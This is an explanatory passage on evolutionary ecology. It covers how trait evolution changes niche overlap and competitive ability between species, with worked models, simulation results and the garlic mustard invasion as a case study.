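Wickman and colleagues give an example of two specialists that coexist until they evolve. Each takes up its preferred resource at a rate of 1.37 and the other at 0.54, for a total of 1.91. A generalist on the same trade-off curve takes up each resource at a rate of 1, for a total of 2. In the simplest case, growth is the sum of each uptake rate times the amount of that resource, minus the death rate. Two equally common specialists then deplete both resources to the same level, R, at which 1.91R equals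 the death rate. A generalist introduced at that point gains 2R, about 5% more than it needs to replace its losses, so it spreads. It lowers R until 2R equals the death rate. Both specialists then die out because they can replace only 95.5% of their losses.

The specialists could coexist, but only while the intermediate type was absent. In MacArthur's model, two species with these uptake rates on equally plentiful and nutritious foods have a niche overlap of 0.68, so either could be up to 1.47 times as good a competitor as the other without excluding it.

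Specialists can also evolve into generalists. When they keep both resources at the same level, an individual that uses the two slightly more evenly than its parents has a higher total uptake, so each species evolves towards generalism. In Wickman and colleagues' model, either one species goes extinct along the way or both converge on the same traits.

They also worked out exactly when two specialists survive evolution. Let E measure how essential the resources are, from 0 for perfect substitutes upwards. Let S measure how strongly the trade-off favours specialists, with negative values if it favours generalists. E and S are the curvatures of two graphs, scaled so that one can compare them. Two consumers can coexist stably before evolution if E is below 1. They remain distinct after evolution only if, in addition, S is greater than E. Specialising must bring enough extra uptake to make up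 for an unbalanced diet. The extreme cases are:

| | Trade-off favours generalists | Trade-off strongly favours specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutable resources | One generalist | Two opposite specialists |
| Essential resources | One generalist | One partial specialist, on either resource depending on where it started |

The rule applies to a spatially uniform environment. Wickman and colleagues also simulated nine landscapes in which the supply of the two resources varied from place to place and movement was limited. Under most conditions, more species survived evolution than in a uniform environment, because different types could adapt to different places. In one landscape, seven consumers persisted on resources so essential that a uniform environment would have supported only one. Substitutable resources with a trade-off that favoured specialists, the combination that preserves two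 species in a uniform environment, produced some of the least diverse landscapes. Two extreme specialists depleted their resources everywhere and left nothing for other species. Faster movement would weaken these effects by making the landscape behave more like a uniform environment.

An intermediate type can also displace a pair of species that use the same resource. One species may grow quickly when the resource is plentiful but crash when it is scarce, while the other grows more steadily. They can coexist if each, when common, creates conditions that suit the other. In *On the sympatric evolution and evolutionary stability of coexistence by relative nonlinearity*, Hartig, Münkemüller and colleagues (2013) found many such pairs that were ecologically stable, but an intermediate strategy outcompeted most of them. Only very specific trade-offs prevented this, and the researchers saw no reason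 to expect such trade-offs to be common in nature. Their result covers species with non-overlapping generations and a constant resource supply.

Severe trade-offs protect specialists. *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* describes a simulation of asexual organisms that compete for perfectly substitutable resources. According to MSUToday's *evolutionary compromises drive diversity*, a university news report on the work, the number of ecotypes (genetically distinct types with their own niches) rose with the severity of the trade-offs, up to one specialist for each resource. Where a trade-off is weak or absent, a generalist can improve on a second resource without getting worse at using the first. In Hausch and colleagues' experiment, for example, a generalist seed beetle adapted to lentils and remained as good at using adzuki beans.

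### Near-identical competitors

If convergence goes far enough, the species become ecologically equivalent, meaning that an individual of one has the same prospects as an individual of the other. The ecologist Stephen Hubbell argued in 2006 that selection should often produce this equivalence, especially in species-rich tropical forests. Seeds travel short distances there and few seedlings survive, so a tree's neighbouring species are largely a matter of chance and change from one generation to the next. No competitor is present consistently enough to drive a species' evolution in one direction. All the species adapt instead to the typical conditions they share, such as deep shade.

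The argument works only if many different species end up with almost exactly the same overall performance. Hartig and colleagues cite a counterargument by Purves and Turnbull, who think evolution is highly unlikely to produce many functional differences that cancel out perfectly. Models with trade-offs have the same difficulty. If every species has the same fixed total uptake and can divide it between resources in any way, very many can coexist, but *Evolution of diversity in metabolic strategies* shows that this depends on the exact form of the trade-off. In simulations by Miller and O'Dwyer, summarised by the American Society of Naturalists, species with a metabolic trade-off behaved almost as if equivalent when there were two resources, but niche differences shaped the outcome when there were many.

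Chance eventually removes all but one of a group of equivalent species, but this can take a very long time. Suppose 10,000 individuals share a habitat, and whenever one dies, the offspring of a randomly chosen individual replaces it. Two equivalent species that start with 5,000 individuals each coexist for about 6,900 generations on average. For trees that take 50 years to reproduce, that is more than 300,000 years. If one species starts with only 100 individuals, the average falls to about 560 generations, and the rare species usually dies out.

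A small difference in competitive ability considerably shortens the time before one species excludes the other. If their niches overlap completely and one leaves 1% more offspring per generation, the other falls from half of their combined population to 1% in about 460 generations. Convergence that removes this last 1% difference could therefore let the two species persist together more than ten times as long, without making their coexistence stable. Kremer and Klausmeier warn that, for this reason, rapid convergence may appear to enhance coexistence for a while.

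Near-identical species can also gather in clusters on the niche line, with gaps between the clusters, as in simulations by Scheffer and van Nes that Hernández-García and colleagues discuss. The clusters lasted a long time but were temporary unless the simulation included extra losses that fell mainly on abundant species, such as losses to predators that concentrate on common prey. These extra losses made each species limit itself more than it limited its near-identical neighbours.

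## Models that track niche overlap and competitive ability together

Convergence and divergence usually change the competitive ability ratio as well as niche overlap. Pastore, Barabás and colleagues tracked the two together in a model where a single trait determines both quantities.

### How one trait sets both quantities

In the model, the members of each species vary around a mean trait value, μ, in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Without competitors, an individual of species i with trait value z grows at the rate

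λi(z) = Ki − z²/θ²

The best trait value is 0, where the rate equals Ki, the species' growth potential. The environmental breadth θ sets how much an individual loses by being away from that value. At z = 2, the loss is 1 if θ is 2 and 0.04 if θ is 10.

Two individuals with trait values z and z′ reduce each other's growth by

a(z, z′) = exp[−(z − z′)²/ω²]

where ω is the competition width. It makes no difference which species they belong to. Subtracting the competition from everyone present from λi(z) gives the individual's actual growth rate, ri(z). If pi(z) is the share of species i that has trait value z, the abundance and the mean trait of the species change as follows:

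dNi/dt = Ni ∫ ri(z)·pi(z) dz

dμi/dt = hi² ∫ (z − μi)·ri(z)·pi(z) dz

Abundance changes at the average growth rate of the species' members. The mean trait rises when members with high trait values grow faster than members with low ones, and it rises in proportion to the heritability, hi². If both species have the same σ, solving the integral for species 1 gives

dμ1/dt = 2h²σ²·[C·(μ1 − μ2)/(ω² + 4σ²) − μ1/θ²]

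Here C is the growth rate that species 1 loses to species 2. Competition pushes species 1 away from species 2, and the environment pulls species 1 back towards 0, as in Morita and Yamamichi's model of displacement.

The same traits give the two quantities in the coexistence condition:

ρ = exp[−(μ1 − μ2)²/(ω² + 4σ²)]

κ1/κ2 = (K1θ² − μ1² − σ²)/(K2θ² − μ2² − σ²)

For a given amount of variation within species, niche overlap (ρ) depends only on the distance between the two species' trait means. The competitive ability ratio depends on how far each mean is from 0, the best value for growth, and on the species' growth potentials, which never change. If both means shift the same distance in the same direction, ρ stays the same but the ratio generally changes. Variation within species raises overlap, because some individuals of each species have traits closer to the other's mean, and it lowers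 growth, because some individuals are always away from the best value.

### One pair at three distances

Let σ = 1, ω = 3 and θ = 5, and let the growth potential be 1.1 for species 1 and 1 for species 2. With the means at 2 and −2, they are 4 apart, so ρ is exp(−16/13), or 0.29. The ratio is (27.5 − 4 − 1)/(25 − 4 − 1), or 1.125. The trait values in the first two rows of the table were chosen to illustrate the formulas and are not simulation endpoints.

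| Mean trait of species 1 and 2 | Niche overlap, ρ | κ1/κ2 | Largest ratio that allows coexistence | Both persist if traits stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −2 | 0.29 | 1.125 | 3.42 | Yes |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.93 | 1.105 | 1.08 | No |
| 1.06 and −2.31 | 0.42 | 1.36 | 2.39 | Yes |

At ±0.5 the two species are slightly closer in competitive ability than at ±2, because both have moved to better conditions. But they cannot coexist, because the largest difference that would allow them to coexist has shrunk much more.

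The last row shows the state at which the push and the pull balance for both species, found by setting both rates of trait change to zero. Species 1 makes up about 69% of the individuals. In this state, each species' distance from 0 is proportional to the other's abundance, so the weaker competitor ends up farther from the best value. Evolution has therefore widened a 10% difference in growth potential into a 36% difference in competitive ability. Coexistence is still secure because overlap is low.

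A pair that begins at ±0.5 also reaches this state, even though it fails the coexistence condition at the start. In a simulation that starts with equal numbers and a heritability of 0.1, species 2 falls to roughly a tenth of the combined population while its mean moves from −0.5 to about −1, where overlap is low enough for it to grow again. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue. With a lower heritability, species 2 would take longer to recover and would become rarer first.

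### Where the simulations ended

Pastore and Barabás ran the model for every combination of four competition widths, 20 environmental breadths, 51 values of K1 from 0.2 to 5, and starting means from −10 to 10. They held K2 and σ at 1 and heritability at 0.1. This gave about 3.5 million runs, each lasting a million time units.

As in Hernández-García and colleagues' model, niche overlap tended to rise in narrow environments and fall in broad ones. If both species have a growth potential of 1, with σ = 1 and ω = 3, the final states are:

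| Environmental breadth, θ | Final mean traits | Final niche overlap, ρ | Largest κ1/κ2 that allows coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | both 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | ±0.79 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
| 5 | ±1.64 | 0.44 | 2.28 |
| 10 | ±2.89 | 0.08 | 13 |

Below a breadth of about 3.7, the environment pulls the species' means together more strongly than competition pushes them apart, at any distance between them, so the means merge. Any difference in growth potential then leads to exclusion. Pásztor, Barabás and Meszéna argue in *Competitive exclusion and evolution* that convergence almost never produces ecologically equivalent species.

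If both species survived, the final values of ρ and κ1/κ2 did not depend on where they started. Either species may end up above or below the best value, but the mirror-image arrangements give the same ρ and ratio. Breadth therefore determines the final values, while the starting positions determine whether the species converge or diverge. At θ = 5, an evenly matched pair that starts at ±0.5 diverges to ±1.64, and one that starts at ±2 converges to the same positions.

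Survival still depends on the starting point. In the worked example, species 2 cannot sustain itself, even alone, while its mean is more than 4.9 from the best value. If it starts much farther away, it goes extinct before it can adapt.

Large simultaneous changes in ρ and κ1/κ2 usually accompanied exclusion, and coexistence was most likely when one of the two had hardly changed. Species can still coexist after a large change in the ratio if their overlap stays low, and if the ratio stays steady, niche divergence can make coexistence easier. Part of the pattern probably arises because, once one species is gone, the survivor evolves to the best trait value, which changes both quantities. A large change may therefore be a result of exclusion as well as a warning of it.

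Pastore and Barabás conclude from these runs that evolution often destroys coexistence. The mechanism is sound within the model, but the proportion of runs that ended in exclusion is weak evidence of how often exclusion happens in nature, because it depends on the values they chose to try. In five of the 20 environments, for example, θ was below 1, and species 2 could not have survived there even without a competitor.

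### Competitors that adapt while rare

The worked pair at ±0.5 fails the coexistence condition and then coexists, because the condition uses the traits of one moment. Yamamichi and colleagues redefine ρ and κ1/κ2 so that the condition allows for adaptation during an invasion. When species 2 is the invader, they use the competition coefficients that both species would have after adapting to a community dominated by species 1. They write these as α21|1 and α11|1. When species 1 is the invader, they use the coefficients that apply after both have adapted to a community dominated by species 2. The two new quantities are:

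ρEE = √(α12|2·α21|1 / (α11|1·α22|2))

(κ1/κ2)EE = √(α21|1·α22|2 / (α12|2·α11|1))

The letters EE stand for eco-evolutionary, and the condition for coexistence keeps its old form.

For the worked pair, the method starts with species 1 alone at the best value, 0. A few individuals of species 2 then grow fastest if their mean is about 3 units away. Repeating the calculation with the roles exchanged gives an eco-evolutionary overlap of 0.79 and a ratio of 1.12, which is inside the limit of 1.27. Each species can therefore recover from rarity if it has time to adapt, as species 2 did after starting at −0.5. These values predict whether the two species persist, but not the overlap of 0.42 and ratio of 1.36 at which they settle. Yamamichi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

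The method matters most when the pair never settles. Their simplest example has two genotypes in species 1, one that copes well with its own species and another that copes well with species 2. Species 2 has only one genotype. From the competition coefficients they give, the three sets of values are:

| When ρ and κ1/κ2 are measured | ρ | κ1/κ2 | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species 1 has adapted to its own kind | 1.15 | 0.65 | Species 2 wins |
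| Species 1 has adapted to species 2 | 0.61 | 2.45 | Species 1 wins |
| Each invader has adapted to being rare | 0.43 | 1.73 | Both persist |

Species 1 competes strongly against species 2 only after becoming rare, so whichever species is rare recovers, and the numbers of both species rise and fall in cycles.

Yamamichi and colleagues also calculated how much of the protection comes from evolution. On a logarithmic scale, the eco-evolutionary niche difference is −ln(ρEE), which here is 0.84. Of this, 0.18 is the average of −ln(ρ) over the two measurements at fixed traits, and the other 0.66 is half the increase in ln(κ1/κ2) when species 1 adapts to being rare. A competitive advantage that passes to whichever species is rare has the same effect as a niche difference, even if the two species use the same resources. If species instead become worse competitors when rare, evolution weakens coexistence.

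All this depends on the rare species adapting before it dies out. Small populations often have little genetic variation, and they may die out by chance before they adapt. Yamamichi and colleagues therefore describe their measure as the greatest invasion rate a rare species could achieve. They suggest that experimenters let populations adapt to being common and to being rare before measuring how they compete. The usual design, which compares sympatric with allopatric populations, tests something different because neither population has necessarily adapted to being a rare invader.

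### When selection makes a species easier to lose

A common species adapts to being common, which can leave it worse off when it becomes rare. Loeuille and Rohr (2026), in *Graphical Approach of the Interplay of Eco‐Evolutionary Dynamics and Coexistence*, draw growth rates and competition as arrows in one plane to show how this happens.

Let aij be the growth rate that species i loses for each individual of species j. This is the earlier αij multiplied by ri. When both abundances hold steady,

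r1 = a11·N1 + a12·N2

r2 = a21·N1 + a22·N2

An arrow from the origin to the point (a11, a21) represents the harm that one individual of species 1 does to each species. An arrow from the origin to (a12, a22) represents the harm that one individual of species 2 does. The equations mean that N1 lengths of species 1's arrow plus N2 lengths of species 2's arrow, laid end to end, reach the point (r1, r2). Both abundances are positive only if the arrow to (r1, r2) lies between the other two.

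The angle between the two competition arrows, Ω, therefore measures how wide a range of growth rates allows coexistence. If the growth-rate arrow reaches species 2's arrow, N1 drops to zero. The angle between those two arrows measures how far species 1 is from extinction, and Loeuille and Rohr call it the resistance of species 1. The resistance of species 2 is the angle between the growth-rate arrow and species 1's arrow.

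Suppose that a11 and a22 are 1, that a12 and a21 are 0.5, and that both species grow at a rate of 1 without competition. Each settles at an abundance of 0.67. A mutation in species 1 then lowers a11 to 0.8, so that its carriers suffer less from crowding by their own species, but it also lowers r1 to 0.9. A carrier gains 0.2 × 0.67, or 0.13, and loses 0.1. The mutation spreads, with these results:

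| | Before the mutation | After it has spread |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance of species 1 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Growth rate of species 1 when rare | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Angle between the competition arrows, Ω | 36.9° | 31.4° |
| Resistance of species 1 | 18.4° | 15.4° |
| Resistance of species 2 | 18.4° | 16.0° |

Species 1 is now more numerous but also closer to extinction. Coping better with its own kind helps only when many of them are present. When species 1 is rare, the trait still slows its growth and provides almost no benefit. Niche overlap has risen from 0.50 to 0.56, although the competitive ability ratio has barely changed.

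Selection would act in the opposite direction if species 1 were initially scarce. At an abundance of 0.2, the same mutation would add only 0.04 to its carriers' growth and subtract 0.1. A mutation with the opposite effects would spread instead, and both Ω and the resistance of species 1 would increase. Loeuille and Rohr express the threshold between these outcomes in terms of the angles and lengths of the arrows, and here their expression simplifies to N1. Selection favours lower self-competition whenever the loss of growth is less than the reduction in a11 multiplied by the abundance of species 1.

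Larger bodies may help an animal resist its competitors but usually slow its population growth. Selection for size therefore makes the species easier to exclude if the loss of growth is the larger effect, and harder to exclude if the relief from competition is larger. An invasive plant that has left its specialist enemies behind can stop putting resources into defences such as tannins, which lets it both grow and compete better. The native plant then becomes easier to exclude and the invader harder to exclude, whether the invader gains more in growth or in competitive ability.

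These examples assume plausible directions of change rather than using measured coefficients. The method gives the effect of selection over the next few generations but does not follow a population to its evolutionary endpoint. Loeuille and Rohr do not separate their angles into niche overlap and competitive ability. They consider this an advantage because it keeps growth rates and competition coefficients explicit.

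### Communities that evolve new members

Pastore and Barabás assume that members of a species mate at random, so neither species can split in two. Lepori, Loeuille and Rohr (2024), in *Robustness versus productivity during evolutionary community assembly*, allow splitting. Their simulated community starts as one type on a niche axis, with growth highest at the centre and competition strongest between similar types. The type first evolves to the centre. If the usable range of resources is wide enough compared with the distance over which types compete, individuals slightly to either side then do better than those at the centre, and the population branches into two. Branching repeats until no further type can establish itself, which happens at six types in their main example.

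Lepori and colleagues measured the whole community with angles like those in the two-species case. The smallest angle between the growth-rate arrow and the edge of the region of coexistence measures how much growth rates can change before the community loses a member. Between branchings, the types moved apart and their niche differences grew. Once there were three or more types, differences in competitive ability also grew, because types near the edge of the axis grow more slowly than those near the centre. On balance, the community became more resistant to changes in growth rates.

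Each branching then undid some of that gain by adding a type almost identical to an existing one. Peak resistance fell with each added type, until a small change in growth rates was enough to remove one of the six. Evolution strengthened the community while the number of types stayed the same but weakened it over the whole history of diversification.

To see whether evolved communities were unusual, Lepori and colleagues generated at least 4,000 random communities for each number of types, keeping only those in which every type could persist. With two types, the evolved community was at least as resistant as 88% of the random ones drawn from all workable positions on the axis. With three to six types, it was at least as resistant as 99% or more. Evolution therefore produced nearly the most resistant arrangement for a given number of types, even though it kept adding types, which lowered the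 maximum possible resistance.

The result also depends on how many species are present at the start. Adaptation raises resistance if there are fewer species than the axis can support after evolution, but if there are more, resistance repeatedly drops to zero and species go extinct until the surplus is gone. Lepori and colleagues think Shoresh and colleagues found evolution so destructive because the simulated plankton communities in that study began with more species than could last once they evolved.

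### Why another model gives a more favourable answer

Barabás and D'Andrea (2016), in *The effect of intraspecific variation and heritability on community pattern and robustness*, used almost the same equations as Pastore and Barabás but got a more encouraging result. They started each simulation with 51 species placed at random along the trait axis. Variation within species was heritable in some runs, which allowed the species to evolve, but not in others. Species that could evolve ended up much more evenly spaced, and their communities withstood environmental change better. The exact heritability hardly mattered, because when it is the same for all species it changes only the speed of evolution.

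Part of the difference comes from growth potential. In Barabás and D'Andrea's simulations, growth depends on an individual's trait, not its species, so K is the same for every species. A species with a poor trait value can evolve a better one, and no species has an advantage that it keeps whatever its trait. If K1 in the worked pair is lowered from 1.1 to 1, the two species settle symmetrically around the best trait value and the ratio becomes exactly 1. A fixed difference in K cannot evolve away, and evolution can magnify it, as it did in the worked pair.

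The two studies also treat exclusion differently. Pastore and Barabás count it as a failure of coexistence, whereas Barabás and D'Andrea measured how robust communities were after exclusions had occurred. In three sample runs with different growth curves, 15, 17 and 17 of the 51 species survived when individuals of a species did not vary. With non-heritable variation, 11, 15 and 10 survived, and with heritable variation, 6, 10 and 8 did. Evolution made the surviving communities more robust partly by leaving fewer species in them, spaced farther apart. The two models therefore differ less on a species' risk of exclusion than their conclusions suggest.

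Barabás and D'Andrea also found a form of coexistence that the formulas above leave out. Two species can have the same mean trait and still coexist if one varies much more than the other. The more variable species is a generalist whose extreme individuals use resources that the specialist never reaches. In one of their examples, with identical means, a competition width of 1.1 and standard deviations of 1 and 3, the definition of ρ gives an overlap of 0.81. Pastore and Barabás set the two standard deviations equal in their simulations, so species whose means merged always overlapped completely. But more variation within species makes coexistence harder unless the means are very close.

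### What the models hold fixed

All five models simplify competition in ways that could change the outcome. Apart from Loeuille and Rohr's graphical method and the models that Yamamichi and colleagues re-examined, they place every species on one trait axis. Pastore and Barabás expect that unrelated traits would give species more ways to differ and so might make coexistence easier. In a preliminary test with several traits, Barabás and D'Andrea found that species were still evenly spaced across all the traits together, but not along any single one.

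Pastore and Barabás also simplify resources, assuming a continuous range that does not evolve. Duckweeds, floating plants that experimenters have used to test these ideas, compete for light, nitrogen and phosphorus, which cannot replace one another. Convergence is more likely on such resources. When Pastore and Barabás wrote, nobody had worked out the formulas for ρ and κ1/κ2 in this case. The many-species simulations also show that the conclusions about pairs do not carry over directly to larger communities.

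The assumption with the largest consequences in Pastore and Barabás's model is that growth potential, K, stays fixed. Species can move along the trait axis for a million time units without either getting better at turning resources into growth. Pastore and Barabás suggest letting K evolve as a next step. In the worked pair, a small change in K would be enough to keep species 2 from invading. With K2 at 1 and the other values unchanged, once K1 passes about 1.25, a few individuals of species 2 could not increase among residents of species 1 at any trait value.

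## When one competitor keeps improving

The coexistence condition does not prevent one competitor's advantage from growing, in growth potential or anything else. If one competitor keeps improving, the other persists only as long as their niche difference makes up for the widening gap.

### How long a niche difference lasts

The calculation that follows is arithmetic on Chesson's condition and does not come from a published model. Let two competitors start evenly matched, so that κ1/κ2 is 1. The ratio then doubles in every period of length T, while niche overlap, ρ, stays fixed. After a time t it has reached

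κ1/κ2 = 2^(t/T)

Species 2 can recover from rarity only while the ratio is below 1/ρ. Setting 2^(t/T) equal to 1/ρ and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the time at which coexistence ends:

t = T·log2(1/ρ)

| Niche overlap, ρ | Largest κ1/κ2 that allows coexistence | Time until coexistence ends | Species 2 at the start, share of its abundance alone | Species 2 halfway through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
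| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.15T | 53% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2 | T | 67% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2T | 80% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.3T | 91% | 69% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 6.6T | 99% | 90% |

Halving the overlap lets species 2 last one doubling time longer, whether the overlap falls from 0.5 to 0.25 or from 0.02 to 0.01. A species that shares a hundredth of its niche therefore lasts less than seven times as long as one that shares half. It also declines later. At an overlap of 0.01, species 2 keeps at least 90% of its solitary abundance for the first half of its remaining time, and it still has about 50% when one doubling remains.

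The abundances in the table are accurate only if populations reach equilibrium faster than the ratio changes. If the ratio changes quickly, species 2 will be more numerous than the table shows, and it will persist for some generations after stable coexistence is no longer possible.

If species 2 is also improving, only the difference between the two rates matters. If κ1 doubles every 10 generations and κ2 every 12, the ratio doubles every 60 generations, because 1/10 − 1/12 = 1/60. At an overlap of 0.5, species 2 would last 60 generations and then lose, even though it would be 32 times as good a competitor as it was at the start. If both doubled every 10 generations, or both every 1,000, the ratio would never change.

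Falling overlap can also keep species 2 alive indefinitely, but only if it falls as fast as the ratio grows. Suppose the ratio doubles every T. If overlap starts at 0.5 and halves every 2T, coexistence ends after 2T, compared with T if overlap stays constant. Both species can persist indefinitely only if overlap halves at least once every T. After ten doublings of the ratio, overlap would have to be below 0.001, which means the two species would depend on almost nothing in common.

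The outcome is different if improvement levels off. Suppose the ratio rises by 30% in one period, by 15% in the next, and by half the previous percentage in each later period. It approaches about 1.73. At an overlap of 0.5, species 2 is excluded only if the ratio exceeds 2, so it survives, though it settles at 18% of its solitary abundance. At an overlap of 0.6 the limit is 1.67, and species 2 dies out. When improvement has a ceiling, how fast a competitor approaches it affects only when the outcome occurs.

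### Whether the weaker competitor can catch up

The weaker competitor sometimes evolves faster than the stronger one. Mougi and Nishimura (2006), in *Evolution of the maturation rate collapses competitive coexistence*, modelled two species that compete as juveniles and again as adults. Individuals of the superior species harm members of the inferior species more than those members harm each other. Individuals that mature early produce fewer offspring. If both species matured at the same rate, the superior one would always win, but they can coexist if their rates differ enough.

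Mougi and Nishimura then let the maturation rates evolve, starting with the superior species maturing quickly and the inferior one slowly. Selection lowered the superior species' rate and raised the inferior's. It acted much more strongly on the inferior species, which had a high birth rate and many juveniles for each adult, so mutants that matured early soon replaced the existing adults. When the inferior species harmed its rival only a tenth as much as the rival harmed itself, evolution led towards the inferior species' extinction. When it did nine-tenths as much harm, the inferior species' adult population grew explosively and evolution led towards the superior species' extinction.

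Stronger selection helps only if there is heritable variation for it to act on. In Mougi and Nishimura's model, as in other models in which evolution depends on new mutations, a trait's rate of change is the product of the mutation rate, the birth rate, the number of adults and the strength of selection. A smaller population therefore needs stronger selection to evolve at the same speed. A gap in competitive ability shrinks the weaker species' population, which slows the evolution that could close the gap. Suppose the pair with an overlap of 0.5 have equal mutation and birth rates and reach the same abundance when alone. To keep pace, species 2 then needs selection 2.7 times as strong as species 1 when κ1/κ2 is 1.5, and 7.2 times as strong when the ratio is 1.8.

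A randomly mating population of 100 loses only about 0.5% of its existing genetic variation per generation, so a species that has recently become scarce may still be able to adapt quickly for a while.

Once a species has begun to decline, its survival depends on evolutionary rescue, which is a race between adaptation and decline. Let the population shrink at first at a rate d per generation, and let adaptation raise its growth rate by a in each generation. From a starting size N0, it reaches

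N(t) = N0·exp(−d·t + a·t²/2)

The population stops shrinking after d/a generations, when N0·exp(−d²/2a) individuals remain. For a population of 10,000:

| Initial rate of decline, d | Gain in growth rate per generation, a | Generations until decline stops | Lowest number of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 50 | 821 |
| 0.2 | 0.004 | 50 | 67 |
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 100 | less than 1 |

A population that declines twice as steeply must adapt four times as fast to keep the same number of individuals alive. The formula also overestimates how well small populations survive, because chance events can eliminate the last 67 individuals. Govaert and colleagues cite a 1995 model by Gomulkiewicz and Holt in which such events strongly hampered the rescue of small populations.

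Models of rescue usually cover either a sudden, severe change in conditions or a gradual one. A rival that keeps improving is a gradual change with no set end. The gain a is then the weaker species' own improvement minus the extra harm from its rival's improvement. If the two are equal, a is zero and the weaker species never stops declining.

Adaptation also doesn't always raise a population's growth rate, although Loeuille and Rohr point out that rescue assumes that it does. Selection can favour a trait that makes the whole population less viable, sometimes to the point of extinction, which is called evolutionary suicide. Govaert and colleagues describe a model in which larger habitat patches select against individuals that move between patches. Fewer individuals then recolonise empty patches, and the species can die out.

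The weaker side has also gained ground in some real cases. For example, a native Californian grass became a better competitor after an introduced grass invaded.

### Weapons that lose their value

As a species gains on its rival, more of its neighbours belong to its own species. This matters if the trait that helps it beat the rival is a handicap among its own kind.

Suppose a plant makes a toxin that harms only other species. Making the toxin reduces the plant's seed production by 5%. The toxin would increase seed production by 20% if all the plant's neighbours belonged to other species, and this benefit shrinks in proportion as fewer of them do. The benefit is 18% when nine-tenths of the neighbours are other species, but only 2% when a tenth are, which is less than the 5% lost. Selection therefore removes the toxin when other species make up less than a quarter of the neighbours, and brings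 it back if they recover to more than a quarter.

Ecologists call this neighbour-dependent selection. Vasseur and colleagues (2011), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics enable coexistence via neighbor-dependent selection*, worked out when it allows two species to coexist. If their niches already differ enough, it makes coexistence more secure. If one species would otherwise exclude the other, selection can still preserve both by making a species the stronger competitor when it is rare and the weaker one when it is abundant. The species' two kinds of individual and its rival then form a rock-paper-scissors loop, as in Yamamichi and colleagues' two-genotype example.

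Lankau (2011), in *Intraspecific trade-offs in competitive ability and the coexistence of competitors*, likewise argues that a genetic trade-off between competing with one's own species and competing with others can stabilise coexistence. The trade-off may also maintain diversity across a landscape of many patches, even when the first species to arrive in each patch keeps the other out. When Wittmann and Fukami (2018) simulated such a landscape, the more common species lost its tolerance to the other's toxins, while the rare species kept its tolerance and could invade some of its rival's patches.

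Becoming common limits improvements in weapons aimed at other species, but not improvements in efficiency. In Shoresh and colleagues' simulated plankton, more efficient mutants keep their advantage as they become common because neighbours of either species draw on the same resources.

### Garlic mustard in North America

Garlic mustard, *Alliaria petiolata*, a Eurasian plant, has invaded woodland in eastern North America. Most plants there depend on soil fungi that supply them with nitrogen, phosphorus and water. Garlic mustard does not, and it releases compounds called glucosinolates that can kill these fungi. Richard Lankau reasoned that the compounds would benefit the plant less once it had displaced its competitors and was mostly surrounded by other garlic mustard.

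Lankau and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary limits ameliorate the negative impact of an invasive plant*, tested this by comparing populations whose ages spanned more than 50 years. They dated the populations from a 140-year record of dried plant specimens. According to the University of Illinois, where Lankau worked, they collected seeds from 44 locations and raised them in one greenhouse, so that differences between the plants would be mostly genetic. Plants from populations more than 30 years old made less of the toxins than those from populations less than 20 years old.

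The researchers then grew garlic mustard in soil from native woodland, removed it, and planted native trees in the same soil. The trees did best in soil where the garlic mustard had come from old populations. Surveys of Illinois vegetation from 1997 to 2001 and from 2002 to 2007 were consistent with this result. Garlic mustard spread more slowly in sites it had occupied for longer, and native plants there were recovering.

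Comparing sites of different ages can mislead if the older populations descend from different introductions. Lankau and colleagues examined genetic markers and concluded that natural selection, rather than chance differences in which plants founded each population, had reduced the toxins. But the invader's evolution may explain only part of the recovery. *How ecological and evolutionary theory expanded the 'ideal weed' concept* attributes the toxins' declining effect partly to greater tolerance among native plants. The University of Georgia's *Study provides first evidence of coevolution between invasive, native species* reports that some populations of clearweed, a native plant, evolved resistance and that garlic mustard appears to be evolving in response. Huang, Lankau and Peng expect rescue through evolution to vary among native species and caution against relying on it to offset the effects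 of invasions.

Another possible explanation does not require evolution. *Residence time determines invasiveness and performance of garlic mustard* (2021) reports that garlic mustard was declining at most monitored sites and proposes negative soil feedback, in which a plant changes the soil in ways that harm later generations of its own species.

The role of the toxins is also in dispute. In an earlier experiment, a single garlic mustard seedling in a small pot eliminated the helpful soil fungi and reduced the growth of sugar maple saplings by more than 75%. Colautti (2025), in *Glucosinolates are probably not novel weapons that promote invasion by Alliaria petiolata*, describes an experiment in which sugar maple saplings grew well beside live garlic mustard from 22 North American sources. Toxin levels varied widely with growing conditions. Genetic families that put more into glucosinolates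 and less into chlorophyll competed less well against both their own species and others.

If Colautti is right, the toxins serve to defend the plant against insects, not to suppress its neighbours. High toxin production would then be a handicap in competition both with other species and with its own, so garlic mustard would face no trade-off between the two. Selection could still have reduced the toxins over time, but this would have made the plant a stronger competitor, which doesn't fit the recovery of native plants. The evidence that garlic mustard's dominance fades with time is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it fades, and the case fits the theory of neighbour-dependent selection without confirming it.

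### A competitor without trade-offs

The ecologists Jamie Kneitel and Jonathan Chase coined the term "Hutchinsonian demon" for an imaginary species that faces no trade-offs and is therefore best at everything, including gathering each resource, reaching new places and resisting enemies. The name refers to G. Evelyn Hutchinson, who shaped the modern idea of the niche.

A species that keeps improving would raise its competitive ability, and it could also take over the resources that protect its rival. Suppose two equally nutritious foods would each stand at 1 unit if nothing ate them. Species 1 takes up food 1 at a rate of 1 and food 2 at a rate of 0.27, species 2 does the reverse, and an individual of either species needs an intake of 0.5 to replace itself. Their overlap is 0.50, and they are evenly matched. If species 1 then raises its uptake of food 2 to 1 without any trade-off, overlap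 rises to 0.87. This lowers the largest ratio of competitive abilities that allows coexistence from 2 to 1.15, while the actual ratio rises to 1.43. Species 1 eats both foods down to 0.25, at which a few individuals of species 2 would each take in only 0.32, less than the 0.5 they need.

A trade-off changes this result. If species 1 could widen its diet only by cutting its uptake of food 1, and ended with an uptake rate of 0.6 for each food, it would leave 0.42 of each, so species 2 would take in 0.53 and could increase.

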